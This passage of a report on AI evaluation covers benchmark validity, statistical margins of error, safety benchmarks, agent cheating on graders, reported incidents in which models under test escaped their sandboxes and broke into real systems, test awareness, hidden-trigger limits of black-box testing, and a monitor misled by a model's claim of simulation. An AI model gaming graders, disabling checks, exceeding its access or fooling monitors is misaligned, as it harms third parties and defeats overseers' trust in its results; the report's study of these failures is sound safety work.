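Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its results as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so calling a benchmark valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for.

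### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also looked at how common such weaknesses are. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the three language conferences). A keyword search left 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those by hand and kept 445, each presenting a new benchmark or a substantial change to an old one.

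Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. The definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested, since these benchmarks target properties such as "harmlessness".

Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. About four in ten included artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. Many authors also used whatever test items were easy to get, 12.3% entirely and another 27.0% in part. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's AIME score would not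 predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Exact match was the most common metric, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. About a fifth required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can lower a model's score even if its answer is otherwise correct. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and about a third compared the models with a human baseline.

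These percentages are not very precise. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. Whether a definition counts as contested evidently depends partly on the reader, and a different team might have arrived at a figure noticeably different from 47.8%. The sample also stops in 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

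The review shows that readers often have no way to tell a good benchmark from a bad one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes beyond the data when it concludes from the same review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". A paper can describe a good test without presenting evidence for it, and GSM8K itself falls short on several points of the checklist that Bean and colleagues derived from their review.

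### What the margin of error refers to

The problem behind the 16.0% figure is the easiest of these to fix. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a reported difference can be real even without a statistical test, but readers need the test to know whether it is noise. Choosing the right test requires deciding what the score estimates.

A model might correctly answer 90% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things this number could describe: benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on these 198 questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. The paper, also known as NIST AI 800-3, comes from NIST's Information Technology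 Laboratory and its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026).

Both figures are uncertain because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The margins of error differ because the estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions were used, and another 198 might have been slightly easier or harder.

Two models could both score about 90% on a benchmark of 198 questions. One always gets the same 178 right and the same 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy has no margin of error, because a second run would produce the same result, but nobody knows whether it would also get one in ten of all similar questions wrong. The other has a 90% chance of getting any question right, so testers can measure its accuracy as precisely as they like by repeating the same questions.

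Suppose testers ask each of n questions k times. Let W be the average variance between answers to the same question, and B the variance in the model's chance of success across questions. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(W/nk), and that of generalized accuracy is √(B/n + W/nk). Asking each question more often reduces W/nk but not B/n, which falls only when testers add questions.

If the model answers each question once, the standard error of generalized accuracy simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 90% on 198 questions has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 points either way. NIST explains in a summary of the paper that using the same formula for benchmark accuracy gives an interval that is too wide.

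Suppose a rival model scores 94%, with an interval of about 3.3 points either way. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 1.7²), or 2.7 points, so the rival's lead is 4 points give or take 5.3. The rival could be anywhere from 1 point worse to 9 points better on questions of this kind. With about 350 questions, a four-point lead would be just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

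But both models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one. A score of 90% is about 178 right answers and 94% is about 186, so the rival must have got eight more of these questions right than wrong. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

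| Only the rival was right | Only the first model was right | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 questions | 0 questions | 0.8% |
| 10 questions | 2 questions | 3.9% |
| 16 questions | 8 questions | 15% |

The gap is four points in every row, but the evidence for the rival is fairly strong in the first two rows and weak in the third. This calculation is quick but requires both sets of answers, so readers of a leaderboard that shows only the two percentages cannot do it.

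Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues go further by using generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the odds of a correct answer. If most models get a question wrong, the question is probably hard. The mixed model uses this information, which separate averages for each model leave out, but it requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

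The team applied the method to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those of simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. It also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for these models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models, either because different questions are hard for people and for models or because the labels are wrong.

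A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but the models were unreliable in a different way on each. On Penguins in a Table, which asks about simple tables of data, each model was fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, but some questions were much harder than others. On Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid, the questions were closer in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more between attempts. Asking several times and taking the most common answer might help a user with the fallacies, but would do little for a table question that the model gets wrong every time.

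The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has developed a related method for cases with little data. Running a single task on the most advanced systems can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models the results as a hierarchy in which repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by benchmark, and benchmarks by domain, such as coding. It estimates all the levels together, so results from one benchmark inform the estimate for a related one where data are scarce.

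Luettgau and colleagues are particularly concerned about safety thresholds. Suppose a developer has decided that a model becomes worrying once it scores above 25% on a test of some dangerous skill. With only the score to go on, the developer would have to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as a risk, which would be odd. If the model gets 20 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%, so the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold.

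In one example from the HiBayES paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the answers gives an overall score of about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning items. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains, at roughly two-thirds. The paper favors the midway score, which seems sensible, but the choice depends on what "overall" ability means, and a company that wants a model for reasoning tasks could reasonably prefer the pooled score.

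Their rule for comparing models, which treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, calls for some caution. A model with very few results has a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrower one, and in that case the testers should conclude that they need more data. They call partly overlapping intervals inconclusive, but the models can still differ. The intervals for the 90% and 94% models above overlap, but in two rows of the table a question-by-question comparison would distinguish the two models.

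### Safety benchmarks

Capability benchmarks usually have right answers, but designers of safety benchmarks must first decide what counts as harm and to whom. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and compares them with the way engineers measure risk. It notes that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 by any technical standard but may score as less safe, because GPT-2 cannot produce the weapon designs that a safety test would check for. A low rate of harmful answers can thus reflect either good safeguards or inability. It can also reflect excessive caution, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals.

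Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of prompts that have worked against models before. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a known kind of harm, for instance by using software to rewrite prompts until one works. Only two look for harms that nobody had anticipated. A model can do well on the fixed lists because its developer trained it to resist those attacks, but that training gives little protection against new ones.

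Engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but most safety benchmarks measure neither. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the benchmarks they reviewed (79%) rely on the share of responses that pass or fail, which gives a rude remark the same weight as usable instructions for making a poison. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

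A model's failure rate on a list of prompts is not the same as the probability of harm in use. Suppose a model complies with 2% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. If someone rephrases a refused request ten times, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Yet 143 of the benchmarks (68%) use isolated, single-turn exchanges.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model complies with a type of harmful request by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Suppose a model complies 2% of the time with each of two types of request, one found in one conversation in 1,000 and the other in one in 100,000. It would give 20 harmful answers per million conversations for the first type and 0.2 for the second. The adjustment is useful, though it assumes that benchmark requests resemble the ones people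 send. It also leaves out severity, and the rarer type may be more dangerous, as it would be if it concerned poisons.

To include severity, they estimate the legal cost of copyright violations. They take one number from the HarmBench benchmark, where GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of the relevant prompts. The other four are assumptions: about 1% of queries are attempts to get the model to violate copyright, 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and damages average about $31,600. Multiplying the five numbers gives a cost on the order of $10,000 a year. They present this as an illustration, and higher damages or a larger platform would raise it a hundredfold or more.

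Their demonstration benchmark, on the mental health of American teenagers, also shows how much depends on the other factors. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, even though both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimates differ mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the use and Claude 3%. A public health agency might want to know where most of the bad advice comes from, but the ratio would be little help to a school choosing between the two models.

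The underlying difficulty is that safety scores can't be checked against a fixed point, as a thermometer can be checked against the freezing point of water. If a toxicity score falls by half, nobody knows whether users come to half as much harm. Designers use a set of prompts to stand in for the harm they care about, then reduce the responses to a number, and each step can lose some of what mattered. Yu and colleagues caution that their manually coded counts indicate trends and are not precise, but with proportions like 81% and 79%, moderate errors would not change the overall picture.

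### Open questions and new guidance

CAISI also treats these matters as unsettled. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, published on its research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". They list 21 open questions in three groups. The first covers how designers can establish validity, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, how to tell whether a model has trained on the test, and when one AI system can be trusted to grade another. The second covers interpretation, including how to express uncertainty, which human baselines to use and what a report should contain. The third covers measurement in real use, such as whether AI changes how well people perform physical laboratory tasks.

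Progress has been greatest on the questions about uncertainty and comparison, through work such as NIST AI 800-3 and HiBayES. In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to evaluation practice more broadly. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, but only for automated benchmarks. Scholars at Princeton University responded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs in which they had measured the reliability of 14 frontier models in twelve ways. Public comments closed in March, but NIST's CAISI news page listed no final version in early December.

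Other governments have already built on the draft. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, inspect the test items by hand where possible, and check automated grading against human judgement. Several of its steps repeat Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so research on construct validity reached official guidance within about eight months. The guide also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. However, it covers neither how to interpret results nor tests of a model's propensities, meaning how the model tends to behave as opposed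 to what it can do, though both are central to claims about safety.

On contamination, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps secret. Organisations submit datasets or models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. Secrecy prevents models from training on the answers, although outsiders then have to trust NIST about the quality of the questions. The programme aims for hundreds of tests but began with three, and with results from a single model. For the question about physical tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

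Most published evaluation results omit settings that someone would need to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that gathers scores from leaderboards, papers and companies and shows readers what information is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the source omitted at least one such setting. The usual omissions were the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the system looks for.

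For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an independent party had published results. The developers reported none of the basic settings, while the independent parties reported an average of 16.6%. For the other 98.2% of pairs, only one party had published results. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had published scores on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these gaps may be noise. But if two teams put the same questions to the same model, their scores should differ only because of variation between runs or differences in set-up, and without the settings nobody can tell which caused a given gap.

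Evaluation Cards show which test settings are missing but cannot supply them. Whoever ran the test chose the settings and could publish them with little effort, so the omissions have more to do with habit and incentives than with science.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

Better statistics can help a buyer judge whether a four-point lead could be due to chance, and help a tester decide how many questions to ask. But they can't correct an error that affects all the data in the same way. Suppose a model would get 80% on questions it has never seen, but 30% of the benchmark's questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 86%. With 100,000 questions, the confidence interval would be only about 0.2 points either side of that score, far from the true figure of 80%.

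Statistical methods can sometimes expose such an error, if someone collects the right comparison data. Testing the model on newly written questions would reveal the contamination, and estimates of question difficulty can point to faulty items, as they may have done for GPQA-Diamond. Psychologists also check whether scores on a test correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities and not with scores on tests of different ones. This check is less informative for AI. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) notes that strong models tend to do well on everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate. A new "reasoning" benchmark may therefore correlate with an established one without measuring reasoning. To make the check more informative, researchers have to remove the effect of general model strength first, or compare scores with something other than benchmarks. Even then, the checks can conflict,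 as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found when it compared tests of economic benchmarks' internal structure with tests of their predictive power.

Generalized accuracy has a similar limit. It refers to questions "similar to" those in the benchmark, which for GPQA-Diamond are difficult science questions with known answers. A working chemist's questions are often vague, and some have no answer yet. The 4.2-point margin doesn't account for that difference, and no formula based on the 198 answers could. To learn how the model does on the chemist's questions, someone has to collect them and test the model on them.

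Other disagreements are about what to measure. Yu and colleagues mention research in which demographic groups systematically gave different harm ratings to the same scenarios. A larger survey would measure that difference more precisely, and a good statistical model would show how much of it comes from age, sex or nationality. But the designers of a benchmark that reports a single harm score still have to choose how to weight the groups and defend that choice.

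## Do test results predict how a system behaves in use?

A benchmark can measure the right thing, with an accurate margin of error, and still poorly predict what a system will do once people rely on it. There are four main reasons. A model may score well without doing the task as intended, or it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and the developer may change the system afterwards. These problems need different remedies. For example, closing every loophole in the scoring of a triage test doesn't help a hospital if the vendor replaces the model a week later.

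### Gaming the score

Gaming is a particular problem in tests of agents, AI systems that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to complete tasks with many steps. An automatic grader usually evaluates only the end result. An agent asked to repair a faulty program, for example, can sometimes pass by disabling the check that the program fails.

In a December 2025 write-up for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent finds an answer it should not have had, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its past tests for both, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating.

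| Benchmark | Intended task | What some agents did | Share of logs where cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Looked up published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in open-source software | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Disabled checks | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploit one particular known flaw | Crashed the server by another route | 4.8% |

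The shares are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. They are also averages across models that behaved differently. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 SWE-bench tasks by tailoring its code to the tests or removing checks, while four other models never did so. Those five passes added one percentage point to o4-mini's score. On CVE-Bench, the 4.8% is larger than the four-point lead that can separate two models on a leaderboard.

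Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, but none guessed correctly. These were models from 2025 and earlier, and NIST expects that more capable models may be better at finding ways to cheat.

Reviewers who read only a few logs can easily miss cheating. If agents cheat successfully in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 logs at random has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. NIST therefore recommends using AI tools to search all the logs, as well as closing loopholes and telling agents clearly what the rules are. Such searches also find cases where a test understates a model's ability, because a model that refuses a task or cannot get a tool to work scores as if it lacked the skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and faulty tool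 use in a review of 6,390 logs.

### When models under test reached real systems

In July 2026, this kind of cheating by OpenAI's models spread beyond the test environment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws, on several models, including a research model that it never meant to release. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI (2026) ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

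OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately but had set up a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

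OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth on 9 September, in an assessment of all four. In each case the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and the model was online. Anthropic describes what followed:

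- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into a third party's system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
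- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit. The command for quitting did not work, and the model went on to break into an outside system.

Such events were rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found the six runs involved in the three incidents reported in July. That is about one run in 23,500, so by the 3/p rule a tester would need about 70,000 similar runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The search missed the fourth incident, and Anthropic then extended it to 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

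Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but isolation is not the only issue. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Agents Accused of Social Engineering*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in at least one of those cases the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

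The incidents exposed common weaknesses in how developers set up tests of dangerous skills. Testers remove safeguards to find the limits of what a model can do, so the model may have fewer protections than the public product. Some tasks had no legitimate solution. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and one model had no working way to give up. Running such a test is itself a use of the system, so it needs its own evidence of safety.

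### Recognising the test

Language models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Schoen, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, say that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The worry is that a model behaves well because it has noticed the test.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised evaluations 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the slightly older Opus 4.1. It also describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it mention being tested less often. The rate of such remarks fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though altering the model's internals could also have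 worsened its behaviour for other reasons.

In Anthropic's incidents, a model made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation, but by September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding events.

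Anthropic built a test version of the exercise to measure how common this behaviour was. An AI auditor simulated the outside world and tried to draw out misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

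These percentages are hard to interpret. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake, and this time it was right. A model that attacks only simulated companies does no damage, but Mythos 5 had already shown that it could mistake a real company for a simulated one. A model that recognizes a test can make the risk look too low by behaving well for the testers, or too high by doing things in an obvious simulation that it would not do elsewhere.

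### Different conditions and changed systems

Small differences in a situation can greatly change what a model does, even when it is not reacting to signs of a test. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the record of its incident and varied what the model saw. With nothing changed, the model took some action towards the real company's system in about 69% of reruns, often just reading pages or data. Adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero, so a test that happened to include that instruction would have missed the problem.

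A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. Results from the model alone would therefore greatly overstate this risk for ChatGPT users, while results from the full product would understate it for researchers who run the model without those protections. Both tests are useful if whoever reports the results specifies which system was tested.

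The same problem arises when a developer changes a system after testing it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the company chose that version for release. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misbehaviour. A customer who receives an update after release faces the same difficulty, because a test can easily be too noisy to detect a change that matters.

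Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added such exercises to its tests, but regards building alignment evaluations representative of a model's behavior in use as an open research problem.

### What testing from outside cannot establish

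*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) treats part of this problem mathematically. In its setup, a tester can see only a model's inputs and outputs. The model may do harm on inputs that set off a hidden trigger, and it behaves exactly like a safe model on all others. A fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in use set off the trigger. L is the average increase in harm when the model is triggered, on a scale from 0 to 1.

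If the tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, the expected error in the estimate of harm in use is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, whatever method the tester uses. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that no test input sets off the trigger. In that case the two models give identical answers, so the tester can only guess which one is being tested.

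One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather. Suppose the car always fails in snow and never otherwise, and one test drive in a thousand is in snow. Its owner lives in the mountains, where half of all drives are snowy. After 100 random test drives, the bound on the error is about 11 percentage points. After 3,000, it is 0.6 points, because by then the tester has probably seen snow. The tester needs 2,996 drives for a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once, which is close to the 3/p rule's estimate of 3,000.

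A tester could choose to drive in snow, so Srivastava also considers testers who choose their inputs. He scatters the trigger over the inputs in an unpredictable pattern, so these testers cannot know where to look. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.02 percentage points for the same trigger rate and 100 inputs. It is small because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The result shows that choosing inputs cleverly cannot reliably find such a trigger, but it does not show that testing misses much harm.

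Srivastava's argument that a model can carry a large hidden risk that no practical amount of testing would find depends on a secret key. Someone in the deployment environment uses the key to create inputs that set off a trigger in the model, which a tester without the key could not do in any feasible time. The argument relies on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption and requires that the tester cannot run the calculation the model uses to check the key. These conditions fit deliberate sabotage better than unwanted behavior a model learned in training. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not show that ordinary models contain such triggers.

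Access to the model's internals would help if the tester had a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity to detect whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it catches plus the share of normal inputs it correctly clears, minus one. Srivastava calculates that 18/(γ²εᵣ²) × ln(12/η) samples from use, and as many from testing, are enough to estimate harm in use to within εᵣ, with a chance of at most η of being further off. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggered and normal inputs, about 62,000 samples from use and as many from testing would be enough for an estimate within five points at 95% confidence.

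The tester therefore needs real inputs from deployment as well as a probe whose error rates are known. A tester who had those inputs and could grade the model's answers would need only about 740 of them, by the same inequality that Srivastava uses. Much of the apparent advantage of looking inside the model thus comes from the deployment data. A probe would be most useful where harm is hard to recognise from the model's answers. Current methods are not yet good enough for this. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity, it found only weak signs that the model's statements about being in a simulation did not match its internal state.

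### Monitoring after deployment

If tests before release cannot cover everything, someone has to monitor systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by CAISI in March as NIST AI 800-4, describes the state of that practice. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal participants, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring.

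| Category | Question | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with; no settled baselines; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Scattered logs; indirect costs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent, with high-quality output? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
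| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complex, changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident reports miss diffuse harms; openly released models are hard to follow |

Some difficulties affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and often do not know what to measure. Basic terms were also unsettled, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A developer may know how its model works but not what a customer's software does with it. Sharing logs would help, but the logs may contain personal data. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, and monitoring costs money and needs staff who are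 hard to hire.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected them. The paper records what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is or test any monitoring method. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those incidents provide some of the missing evidence on whether monitors work. Anthropic ran the transcripts through one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the event. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour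 reliably, but Anthropic had built them to detect this kind of escape, so they have not yet been tested on a failure that nobody expected.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict behaviour in use is to make forecasts from the results and check them. Psychologists call a test's ability to predict later outcomes its predictive validity. Before launching the triage tool, a hospital would write down the share of urgent patients it expects the tool to send to the waiting room, a range for that estimate, and how it will count these cases. After six months, doctors who do not know the forecast would review a random sample of cases, including patients the tool judged not to be urgent. The hospital would then compare the result with its forecast and with a simple alternative, such as a forecast that assumes nothing has changed since the previous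 version.

One success could be luck. If 50 hospitals did the same and each gave a 90% range, about 45 of the ranges should contain the true figure. Each hospital would also have to record when nurses overruled the tool, because a forecast of many mistakes can look wrong if the nurses caught them.

Most organisations do not keep such records. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced the model to randomly chosen groups, logs disagreements with clinicians and watches for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure, so it cannot tell whether the model improved on earlier care or when the figure is out of date.

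OpenAI has run a study close to this design on its own chatbot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in earlier conversations between users and a deployed model. Graders then count undesirable behaviour in the replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. OpenAI registered in advance its predictions for 20 types of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

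The study concentrated on behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little has changed. Among these, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a forecast based on deliberately challenging prompts. Its estimates of the rate were closer than those from the challenging prompts in all four comparisons, and closer than the previous model's rate in 8 out of 11. These are small numbers, and a simulation no better than the previous model's rate would still be closer in at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. The new model mentioned being in a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and more often in traditional evaluations.

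This is the best evidence so far that a test before release can forecast behaviour afterwards, but it covers only behaviours common enough to appear in ordinary conversations. Sampling past chats would probably miss something that happens once in 23,500 runs of an unusual hacking exercise. Agents are also harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files, tools and websites that respond to them.

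Outsiders cannot easily repeat the study either, since OpenAI holds the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether publicly available chats could be used instead. If so, governments and independent researchers could make their own forecasts, though they would still need the developer's figures to check them.

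## What is missing between a test result and a justified decision to deploy?

Suppose the hospital's forecast proves right, and its triage tool sends 0.8% of urgent patients to the waiting room. The hospital still has to decide whether 0.8% is acceptable, which patients the figure covers, what to do about harms that nobody tested for, and how long the evidence will stay valid. Engineers in older industries use a documented process to work through such questions. MITRE and the US defence department have each published one for AI, but both processes leave the hardest decisions to their users' judgement.

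### A hospital robot in four steps

Robbins and colleagues describe five pilots of MITRE's process, on systems that included a policy search tool, an augmented-reality microscope and the hospital robot that reads vital signs with a camera. Assessors go through four steps before deployment, repeat them as needed, and record the results in an AI Assurance Plan, which stays with the system for the rest of its life. Four of the plan's 13 parts cover the assurance work, including who does it and who approves it. Three describe the system, its requirements and its risks. The other six are protocols for later in the system's life, such as how to monitor it, handle incidents and control changes.

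| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What is left to judgement |
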